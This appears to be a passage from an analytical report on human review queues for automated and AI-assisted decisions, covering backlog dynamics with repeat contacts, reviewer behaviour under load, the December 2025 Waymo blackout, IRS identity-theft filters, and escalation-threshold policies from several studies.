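At 5%, the backlog reaches about 531 and prompts nearly 27 repeats an hour, more than the reviewers can absorb. The backlog goes on growing although the defect has gone and demand is back to normal. Fifty working hours later it stands at about 1,100 items. The tipping point is the backlog at which repeats consume all the spare capacity:

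tipping point = spare capacity ÷ repeat rate = 24 ÷ 0.05 = 480

A team with little spare capacity reaches its tipping point at a much lower repeat rate.

| Reviewers | Time to clear, no repeats | Time to clear, 2% an hour | Repeat rate above which the backlog never clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 92 hours | never | 1.1% an hour |
| 14 | 44 hours | 124 hours | 2.2% an hour |
| 16 | 20 hours | 27 hours | 4.6% an hour |
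| 20 | 8 hours | 9 hours | 10% an hour |

The calculation pessimistically assumes that repeat contacts prompt further repeats. Someone who has called twice about one case counts as three waiting items and becomes three times as likely to call again. If only the original items prompted repeats, the backlog at 5% would stay near 530 for several hours, then clear after more than 50 working hours, which is over a week. The 2% and 5% rates are invented, but an office can estimate its own by dividing the repeat contacts it receives in an hour by the number of items waiting.

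The office can break this loop by merging each repeat contact into the case that is already open, which keeps the number of decisions the same however often people call. If merging takes a reviewer one minute, a repeat takes a tenth as long as a new item, and even at a repeat rate of 5% the backlog clears in about 21 hours. The office needs a way to recognise the case, such as a reference number that works across telephone, email and web forms. It also needs to count merged contacts as finished work, because otherwise a reviewer whose manager counts closed items has a reason to leave duplicates separate.

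Researchers have long studied repeat callers using *retrial queues*, models in which people who fail to get through join an "orbit", an imaginary waiting area, and call back later. *Retrial Queueing Models* (2019), a survey, describes two groups of such callers in call centres, those who find no agent free when they ring and those who give up after waiting. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (Ding, Remerova and colleagues, 2013) adds people who call again after speaking to an agent. Its model treats callers as a continuous flow, described by three differential equations, and estimates the total arrival rate, including repeat calls. Planners can then put that rate into the Erlang A formula, which otherwise leaves returning callers out.

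A telephone queue is safer than a review queue in that repeat attempts don't lengthen it. A caller has to hang up before redialling, so the new call replaces the old one. When someone resubmits an item for review, the original stays in the queue and the duplicate joins it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer engineers use the term "metastable failure" for a system that stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which summarises earlier research, these failures need a trigger, such as a burst of demand, and a feedback loop that keeps the overload going. One study it cites found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, over a decade were metastable failures.

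The most familiar type is the retry storm, in which software that gets no answer sends its request again. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates one with a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Its utilization is 86%, the same as the example office would have with 14 reviewers. The sender repeats any request left unanswered for four steps. The server recovers after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the backlog grows without limit, even though new demand has returned to 30. The server stays busy, but it uses much of its capacity to answer copies of requests it has already handled. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same outcome for a single server, whose queues stay full while its useful work remains close to zero.

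The usual emergency response is to turn away some demand. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that better scheduling removes the cause. In their simulation, the failure disappears if senders wait longer before each new attempt, but some requests take longer to get an answer. Putting retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first can also prevent the failure, without that delay. A review office would do this by handling first contacts before repeats. Each person who gets an answer stops calling, and a reviewer can quickly close the leftover duplicates.

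An outage can last much longer than the fault that started it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that on 19 and 20 October 2025, errors in the DynamoDB database lasted just under three hours, from 11:48 pm to 2:40 am, but the whole event did not end until 2:20 pm. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, was down for 12 hours after the database recovered. These times are consistent with a backlog that outlasts its cause, but they do not by themselves show that retries prolonged the outage.

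Computer systems provide good evidence that the loop exists, but not that it would be as strong in an office. The simulated sender retries every four steps forever, while people give up or go elsewhere. A reviewer can also recognise a duplicate at a glance, unlike the simulated server.

### How fast reviewers work under pressure

The backlog equation uses a fixed capacity, but reviewers may work faster when they see a long queue and slower when they are tired. Small changes in speed have a large effect because spare capacity is only a quarter of the total. If the 16 reviewers worked 10% faster from the start of the incident, the backlog would peak at about 440 and clear in 13 hours. If they worked at normal speed during the incident and 10% slower afterwards, clearing it would take 33 hours, and at 25% slower they would never clear it.

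Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured both effects at a large American teaching hospital. They first looked at about 17,000 trips by porters who move patients. When the share of busy porters rose by 20%, trips became about 3% shorter. But after four hours in which that share ran ten percentage points above the average for the shift, trips took about 0.9% longer. The porters and their managers also said people visibly slowed down towards the end of busy shifts.

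The effects were larger for 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients. When the unit had 10% more patients, stays were about 20% shorter, a drop of more than two days. But after a week in which the unit was 1% fuller than average, stays were about 2% longer. If that relationship held for larger increases, a week at 10% above average would cancel the whole reduction. Length of stay is a rough measure of how fast staff work, because a hospital can also shorten it by sending patients home earlier.

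Other studies disagree about whether load lengthens or shortens service times. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* used two years of data from 203 Californian hospitals and found that stays lengthened as hospitals filled up, then shortened beyond a tipping point, when doctors discharged patients early to make room. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed this literature and concluded that the effect depends on the mechanism. In a 1954 study of toll booths in New York, for example, drivers who had queued for longer had their change ready, so each payment took less time. In a call centre, agents slowed down after taking many calls without a long break.

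Delasay and colleagues separate the time a person spends on a task into the amount of work involved and the speed at which the person does it. The same distinction applies to reviewers. A reviewer who cuts handle time from ten minutes to eight may be working faster by concentrating harder, or may be doing less work, having stopped reading the attachments, but the manager's figures show the same gain in capacity either way.

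The evidence better supports planning for a short burst of extra speed than for a sustained one. A four-hour incident might fall within that burst, but the 20 working hours needed to clear the backlog come afterwards, when fatigue is more likely. None of these studies measured people deciding escalated cases, so the size of the speedup, or of any slowdown from fatigue, is unknown for a review queue.

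### Whether reviewers check less carefully

Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically why a reviewer with a long queue might choose to check less. In their model, the reviewer looks briefly at an AI draft and judges that it has a probability π (pi) of containing an error. An error that gets through costs K. Checking reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ (kappa), so that after r hours of checking it is π × e^(−κr). Each hour of checking also has a cost θ (theta), because it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer chooses r to minimise the total:

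total cost = θr + Kπ × e^(−κr)

The best choice is to go on checking until another minute would cost more in delay than it saved in errors. For some drafts, even the first minute costs more than it saves. These are the drafts with a risk below:

π* = θ/(κK)

The reviewer passes drafts without checking them if their risk is already at or below π*, and checks each of the others until its remaining risk falls to π*. A longer queue raises θ, which raises π*, so the reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the others.

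The cost of delay depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how much checking the reviewers do, so the model solves for the two together. In one numerical example, the drafts become riskier while the number arriving stays the same, and the threshold π* rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers check a draft with a 20% chance of error before the change but not after it. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, checking time falls from about 46 minutes to 13. Reviewers therefore spend the least time checking each risky draft when risky drafts are most common, as they are during an incident. In this model, they do so because they are making a sensible trade between errors and delay, not because they are tired or careless.

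This result is derived from the assumptions that reviewers can judge the risk at a glance, may pass a draft without reading it, and take everyone else's wait into account. A benefits officer who has to give reasons for each decision has less freedom to skip the check, but could still approve the software's suggestion after a quick look.

Studies have found both gains and losses in accuracy under heavy load. Kc and Terwiesch found that patients who entered an overworked surgery unit were more likely to die in hospital. When load had been ten percentage points above normal over the previous week, the risk of death was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%, though the true increase could be anywhere from about half a point to four points. The number of patients in the unit at the time had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital. Early discharge was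 associated with more deaths in the following 30 days, but the increase was less than one death per thousand cases. The harm seems to come more from prolonged overwork than from a busy day, though other differences between busy and quiet weeks could explain part of it.

The closest evidence on reviewing AI output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

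| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. This suggests that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra volume in other ways. Interviews with developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) similarly suggest that a growing volume of changes may push reviewers towards AI review tools.

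A backlog can seem to clear when it has not, as happened at the company. The slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and that figure fell in early 2026. But for changes that received written comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues point out that the company had shortened the overall delay by sending fewer changes through careful review, which remained slow.

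Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size by the same author. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures would miss many defects and any gradual increase in how hard the code is to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for. The company also had months to adapt to its growing workload, much longer than the hours an office has during an incident.

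*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of the gap.

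A manager who watches only the queue is unlikely to notice a loss of accuracy. Suppose the example office's reviewers cut their handle time to eight minutes while clearing the 480 items, and get 15% of their decisions wrong as a result. If a third of the people affected make contact again, as in the earlier example, the backlog still clears in about 11 hours instead of 20. Hurrying would lengthen the queue only if more than 60% of the decisions were wrong. In those 11 hours the reviewers issue about 200 wrong decisions, and about 140 of the people who receive them never get in touch.

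## Four documented surges

Most of the figures so far come from an invented office, because companies rarely publish counts from their own review queues. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in to help a car, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Public records describe four surges in some detail, though none has a complete set of figures. One happened one evening in San Francisco, when a blackout stranded Waymo's driverless taxis. The other three were at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, whose fraud filters held back refunds in 2015, 2021 and 2026 until taxpayers proved who they were.

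### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

At Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, software drives the cars, but a car that is unsure what to do can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer these questions but do not watch or steer the cars, and that the software can use or reject their advice. Each question is therefore an escalation, and the assistants act as reviewers, though with less authority than a benefits officer.

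Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car asks a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Three sources give times for what followed. Waymo (2026) answered the state regulator's questions in writing. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive.

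| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; cars cross without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
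| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Waymo and the city disagree about the afternoon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic lights in the first hours, but the city was already calling the hotline by about three o'clock. Hourly request counts would show whether the surge began earlier than Waymo says or those first calls concerned cars that had stopped for other reasons.

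#### How many cars stopped

Waymo did not tell the regulator how many requests there were that evening or on a normal one. The closest published figure is the number of stoppages. The regulator counts a stoppage when a car stays still for at least 120 seconds and cannot continue without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company at first withheld this figure too, calling it a trade secret. Waymo later disclosed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

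News reports of nearly 1,600 stoppages are therefore correct, but some accounts confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those 11 hours, so some must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out.

The number of stoppages may be higher or lower than the number of requests, because it leaves out every request that an assistant answered within two minutes and includes stops unrelated to dark lights, such as cars stuck in traffic jams that the blackout caused. Waymo adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure that the car needed help.

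In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, a little over 60, someone had to come and move it. Waymo knows of two cases in which police, firefighters or other first responders moved the car. The city found at least four and thinks its records miss many more.

Waymo has not told the city how long the stops lasted, so nobody outside the company can work out the total delay. If the stops averaged ten minutes, then by Little's law, an average of about 24 cars would have been stopped at once over the 11 hours, with many more in the early evening.

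#### The contacts

Waymo did not say how many riders contacted it. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes.

Over five hours, the city's calls took up about half of one dispatcher's time. They would have taken even less of Waymo's, since the dispatchers were mostly waiting. These calls alone could hardly have overwhelmed the hotline, so either very few people were answering it or they were busy with something else. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for slow responses to both the hotline and the cars. Waymo's event response team, which deals with emergency services, is part of its remote assistance operation.

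If Waymo's explanation is right, a large surge of escalations delayed a few calls that mattered far more. A planner who looked only at the offered load would have treated those calls as negligible. A disabled car stopped an ambulance that the city had sent out at 5:14 pm. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine heading to a burning building in Chinatown, and a dispatcher who called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

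Other complaints reached the city instead of Waymo. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Residents reported most of them through 311, the city's non-emergency line. Calls to 911 rose by only about 40% that day, so a general increase in calls does not fully explain the sevenfold rise in vehicle incidents. But the comparison uses only one ordinary Saturday, and the city says its staff were too busy to record every incident.

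The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company then too. The city mentions no surge of requests from cars that day, though there may have been one. The earlier failure suggests that the hotline was understaffed or badly organised even without a blackout, so the surge in requests may not have caused all the delays in December.

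#### The assistants

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a worldwide fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. All its cities share these assistants. About half the workforce is overseas, and The Voice of San Francisco lists the locations as Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The number on duty on the evening of 20 December is unknown, as are the handle time and the normal load.

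The load on Waymo's remote assistants can still be roughly estimated. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that Saturday. Suppose that 2,000 of those crossings fell in the busiest hour, that a car asked for confirmation every time, and that each answer took a minute. The requests would have kept about 33 assistants busy, nearly half of a team of 70 that also had to serve every other city. If cars had asked at only one crossing in ten, they would have needed about three assistants.

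Waymo has said its cars "may occasionally" request confirmation. If that was still true during the blackout, a team of 70 should have coped. More likely, the cars sent requests much more often than usual, answers took several minutes, or few assistants were free. Each would call for a different remedy, and only Waymo has the data to tell which explanation is right.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. In its written answers, Waymo does not mention a network failure and blames the volume of requests. The difference matters for staffing because extra assistants cannot help a car without a connection.

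#### How it ended, and what Waymo changed

Waymo ended the surge by suspending service at 5:55 pm, then parking its cars or calling them back to depots. It let passengers finish their trips. Public reports of stuck cars were most frequent in the two hours after the suspension, probably because many cars were still on the streets. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

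The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told the city's supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA lists more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. Waymo told the supervisors that it could now bring in staff more easily during major incidents but would not say how many.

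A fix for dark traffic lights won't help with other shocks. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Neither report shows whether remote assistants were overloaded.

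#### What critics said

Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many simultaneous requests for help from its cars. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

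Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the city's hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. That is close to saying that capacity should be set for peak demand. Waymo replied that it studies demand in detail and can add assistants when necessary. If it added any on 20 December, it added too few or added them too late. When asked about the city's difficulty in reaching the company, one of Waymo's managers conceded that "we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

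The surge happened without the model getting worse. The cars followed a cautious rule that had produced a manageable number of requests in small outages, but this time an outside event triggered it at hundreds of junctions on the same evening. The rule's failure to scale could be called a defect, but Waymo had not released a faulty version and nobody had fed its cars bad data.

### IRS identity-theft filters

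The IRS uses filters to look for tax returns that a thief may have filed in someone else's name to collect a refund. When a filter flags a return, the IRS suspends it and writes to the taxpayer, who must verify their identity online, by telephone, or sometimes at an IRS office (Government Executive, *Taxpayer advocate highlights challenges for legit taxpayers tagged as fraudsters*, 2023). The refund stays frozen in the meantime.

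This procedure turns escalations into inbound contacts. In the example office, a flagged case goes straight to a reviewer, but at the IRS, staff start work on a flagged return only after the taxpayer calls. A thief has less reason to call than an honest taxpayer whose refund is missing, so the number of calls depends mainly on how many legitimate returns the filters stop.

Much of the evidence comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that reports to Congress on taxpayers' problems. It publishes the filters' false-positive rate, which is the share of suspended returns that turn out to be legitimate. A rate of 34% means that about a third of suspended returns are legitimate, not that the IRS suspends a third of all legitimate returns.

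#### The 2015 season

In 2015 the false-positive rate was 34%, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS should provide ID theft victims with a single point of contact* (2020). The Tax Adviser (2015), a professional journal summarising the Advocate's findings, reports more than 3.8 million suspended returns. These figures imply that about 1.3 million legitimate taxpayers had to prove who they were.

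In some of the busiest weeks, fewer than one caller in ten reached staff on the number the IRS had told them to call. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a caller who kept trying would need ten attempts on average. The Tax Adviser reports an average wait of 60.2 minutes in the week of 7 February. Neither source gives the number of calls or the number of staff answering them.

The rush was predictable, since the filing season falls at the same time every year. Even so, the IRS had 671,773 open identity-theft cases at the end of May, 69% more than a year earlier. That total covers identity-theft cases in general, so the filters may account for only part of the increase.

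#### The pandemic season of 2021

The Taxpayer Advocate Service later asked the IRS to limit the false-positive rate to 35% for 2018 and 20% from 2019. The IRS replied that identity thieves were becoming more sophisticated. In 2021 the rate was over 61%, three times the proposed limit, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024).

A higher false positive rate means more callers for the same number of suspended returns. If the filters had again suspended 3.8 million returns, a rate of 61% would have affected about 2.3 million legitimate taxpayers, compared with 1.3 million in 2015. An office that planned its telephone staff from the number of suspensions alone would have had only a little over half the staff it needed.

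The Advocate's account does not give the actual number of suspensions in 2021 or the number of calls, but it does report that fraudulent returns increased significantly during the pandemic. Because of that increase and a paper shortage, the IRS decided to send each affected taxpayer only one notice. Anyone who missed it got no reminder to call, so the decision may have reduced contacts while leaving more refunds frozen.

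#### The 2026 season

The telephone data are better for 2026, but data on the filters are missing. Taxpayers made about 2.4 million calls to the identity-check line in the filing season up to 18 April, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (2026). The IRS answered 19% of them, after an average wait of 20 minutes. Government Executive reported a "level of service" of 31% on the same line for most of fiscal 2023, but that period is longer and includes quieter months.

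IRS staff answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls, or about 456,000. The number of people who needed help could have been close to that or several times higher. If everybody redialled until they got through, about 456,000 people called just over five times each, and the IRS had enough staff to serve them all once but needed to answer them sooner. If nobody redialled, 2.4 million people called, four fifths of them gave up, and the IRS would have had to answer about five times as many calls to serve everyone. It could find out which case is closer to the truth by counting distinct callers or the tax returns they called about.

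#### Staff with two jobs

The IRS also has a separate unit for identity-theft victims' cases, and in the busy season it temporarily assigns some of the unit's staff to answer phones. The Daily Herald reports that the unit's average processing time rose by 120 days between fiscal 2023 and 2024, although the unit appears to have closed more cases. The Advocate recommended keeping these staff on casework during peak season.

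The IRS refused to exempt all of them. According to its reply, published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, it assigns them to the telephones last and takes them off first. It also fully trained about 300 additional employees in the unit's work and paid for overtime. It is unclear how much of the 120 days came from telephone duty, but calls and casework draw on the same reserve of staff at the busiest time of year.

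Unlike Waymo's blackout, the IRS problem returns every filing season. High false-positive rates may come from poor filters, or from a deliberate choice to inconvenience honest taxpayers rather than pay thieves. The IRS has not reported a sudden fault that would show which is the cause. Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate finds problems with tax refund delays and taxpayer service* reports a false-positive rate of 71% for other IRS filters, which look for refund fraud without identity theft, so the identity-theft filters' high rate is not unusual within the agency.

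### Which streams rose

Commonwealth Bank of Australia may have had a similar surge in 2025, but the evidence is too thin to count it. In August the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI system, then reversed the decision and said it had made the announcement in "error", according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. International Business Times' *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) adds that the system was a voice bot and that the reversal followed pushback and evidence that call volumes had not fallen as expected, but it gives no call figures and does not identify the source of that evidence. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that the bank overestimated how far calls would fall, and does not show that the bot caused extra calls or passed more of them to staff.

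Such a forecast can be highly sensitive to the chatbot's success rate. By May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a person. If that rate fell from 90% to 80%, staff would have twice as many conversations to handle.

The four better-documented cases compare as follows.

| Surge | Escalations | Inbound contacts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Rose sharply, but no count of requests; 1,593 stoppages | 31 hotline calls; 42 reported incidents, against 6 a week earlier | No figure for the evening; about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 |
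| IRS, 2015 | More than 3.8 million returns suspended | No count of calls | No staff figure; fewer than one caller in ten got through in some weeks |
| IRS, 2021 | No count of suspensions; over 61% of them legitimate | No figure | No figure |
| IRS, 2026 | No figure | About 2.4 million calls | No staff figure; 19% of calls answered |

Only the Waymo case shows both streams rising above their normal level within the same few hours. A blackout caused that surge, so the case supports the claim that one event can raise both streams, but not the narrower claim about model defects. In the IRS's 2015 season, the filters stopped millions of returns while the telephone line was overloaded. But the letters told people to call, so the two streams would have risen and fallen together even if the filters had worked as intended. The 2021 figures cover only the filters, and the 2026 figures cover only the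 calls.

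## Controlling what enters the queue during an incident

Waymo ended its surge in San Francisco by taking cars off the streets, which stopped new requests from reaching its assistants. A review office can also limit its inflow, usually faster than it can add staff. The quickest control is the escalation threshold. Raising it keeps the queue short but lets a faulty model decide more cases without review, while lowering it sends more of the model's uncertain cases to reviewers, who may already have more work than they can finish.

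### When to escalate a case

Wang and Rachev look for the threshold that minimises total cost over time. When a case arrives, the system knows its risk score, how many items the reviewers already have, and whether the model is working normally. It should escalate the case if:

expected cost of automating it ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay it adds

The first term is the average damage that the model's errors would do in cases with that score. The last term is the harm from making other items wait longer, the paper's "shadow price" of capacity.

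In the example office, an extra item in a normal hour adds five to six minutes to the total wait across all items. At the start of an incident it adds 24 hours, because the backlog stays one item longer until it clears 24 working hours later. If a review costs $10 and an hour of waiting costs $1, the office should normally escalate any case that would cost just over $10 or more to automate. At the start of an incident, this threshold rises to about $34. It falls again once the office escalates fewer cases, because the queue will clear sooner.

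The best threshold for admitting an item to the queue rises with the backlog, because an item that joins a long queue delays every item behind it, while one that joins a short queue may not delay any.

### When the model gets worse

A fault in the model raises the expected harm from error at each risk score, which is a reason to lower the escalation threshold and send reviewers more cases. But risky cases will also keep coming while the fault lasts, so reviewers' time becomes more valuable, and that favors escalating less.

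Wang and Rachev show that the threshold should fall if the smallest rise in the cost of automating, across all risk scores, is at least as big as the largest rise in the cost of delay, across all backlogs. This condition is very demanding. In their own simulation, the cost of automating a case is 50 times the square of its risk score in normal times and 100 times the square when the model is degraded. The rise is almost nothing for a score near zero, so the condition holds only if the fault never makes delay more costly.

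A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which compares the two increases only at the current threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the cost of automating rises by 4.5. The threshold should fall if the cost of delay rises by less than that, and it did fall in the simulation.

This result compares a healthy and a faulty model at the same backlog, but during an incident the backlog grows, which pushes the threshold back up. An office that followed the rule would escalate more cases when it first noticed the fault and fewer as the queue filled. Wang and Rachev call the queue a "safety capacitor", which stores risky work in bad periods and releases it in good ones. This is easier when bad periods are short. In the simulation they last five minutes on average, six times as long as a review, while the example incident lasts 24 times as long as one.

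The rule also works only if the risk scores still rank the riskiest cases first. Suppose a defect causes 240 wrong decisions an hour, spread evenly across the 2,352 cases the example office normally automates. Lowering the threshold until 6% of cases escalate would give reviewers 96 more cases an hour, enough work for 16 more people. In those extra cases, reviewers would find about ten of the 240 errors.

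### What the simulation found

Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation service for 10,000 minutes, with the model in its degraded state a fifth of the time. Ten tasks arrived each minute, and each of five reviewers could finish 1.2 a minute. The paper gives their combined capacity as 7.5 a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6. Both figures are below the arrival rate, so the reviewers could not review everything. The simulation assigned a cost of 2 to each review and 0.5 a minute to each item waiting or under review.

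| Threshold | Average cost | Average items waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Follows the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Follows the queue and the model's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Adjusting the threshold as the queue changes accounts for about 97% of the saving. Also adjusting it as the model's reliability changes reduces the cost by only another 3.5%, but it nearly halves the rate of severe errors.

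These figures probably overstate the value of watching the queue, because the fixed threshold was a poor one. It left only 0.22 items in the system on average, which by Little's law means reviewers received about 3% of the tasks. Its cost of 58.37 a minute was close to the 64 or so that automating everything would have cost at the stated prices, so much of the improvement may come simply from sending reviewers more tasks.

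A fixed threshold of 0.28 would send reviewers about 4.6 tasks a minute. Using Erlang C and the paper's stated costs, the total cost would be about 22 a minute, less than the 26.05 of the supposedly optimal policy. No fixed threshold can beat a policy that minimises average cost, but this policy was designed to minimise discounted costs, which give less weight to the future, and that may explain part of the gap. The argument for watching the queue still holds, but the simulation is a poor guide to how much a real office would save.

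### Enough capacity on average

Wang and Rachev also ask when no threshold can work. An organisation sets a limit on the expected cost of errors in automated cases. For each state of the model, that limit determines the smallest number of cases that must go to reviewers. If the long-run average of this number is below the reviewers' capacity, some policy can keep the expected error cost within the limit and the expected queue finite. If it is above their capacity, the organisation must exceed its error limit, let the queue grow indefinitely, hire more reviewers or turn work away.

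A finite queue can still be very long. The example office receives about 75 escalations and contacts an hour on average, including those during incidents, and its 16 reviewers can finish 96. The office passes the test easily, yet each incident still adds 480 items to the backlog. A team of 13, with a capacity of 78 an hour, would also pass, but it would need 92 hours to clear the backlog from one incident. A manager can use the theorem to show that a team is too small, but not that it is big enough to answer on time.

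### Errors that come back as contacts

In Wang and Rachev's model, automating a case leaves the queue unchanged. In the example office, part of the work comes back as contacts.

The earlier defect affects 240 cases an hour, of which the system escalates 96. If the office stops escalating altogether, reviewers are spared 144 escalations an hour, but all 240 affected people receive a wrong decision. Inbound contacts rise to 104 an hour, as before, which is still more than the team can finish.

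After four hours, the backlog is 32 items instead of 480. But the office has issued at least 384 more wrong decisions, and about 256 of the people who received them never contact the office.

### Choosing which cases to review

A single threshold takes no account of how many similar cases are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that does. In their model of a social network, software decides at once whether each post stays up, and a reviewer may later reverse the decision. A wrong decision does harm until somebody corrects it or people stop viewing the post. The system sends a post to reviewers only if:

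weight × expected loss without a review ≥ posts of the same type already waiting

With a weight of 0.5 per dollar, a post with an expected loss of $40 joins the queue if no more than 20 of its type are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system multiplies each type's queue length by how fast people can review that type, then takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

Limiting the queue for each case type suits incidents because it needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. If a defect produces many cases of one type, that type's queue fills and the system stops adding to it, while cases of other types still reach reviewers. The limits work less well if the defect affects several types.

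A small example in the paper shows why extreme policies fail. One post arrives in each period, and the only reviewer takes two periods per post on average. An ideal schedule reviews half the posts, preventing half the harm. Letting the software decide everything prevents none of it. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows until most reviews come after people have stopped viewing the post, and at least two thirds of the harm remains. A fixed score threshold for review can do as badly as software alone, since all the posts might score just below it.

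Choosing cases by expected loss can leave a class of errors undiscovered. In one example, text posts are harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but people view the videos for a much shorter period. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video. With no reviews to learn from, the system keeps every video up.

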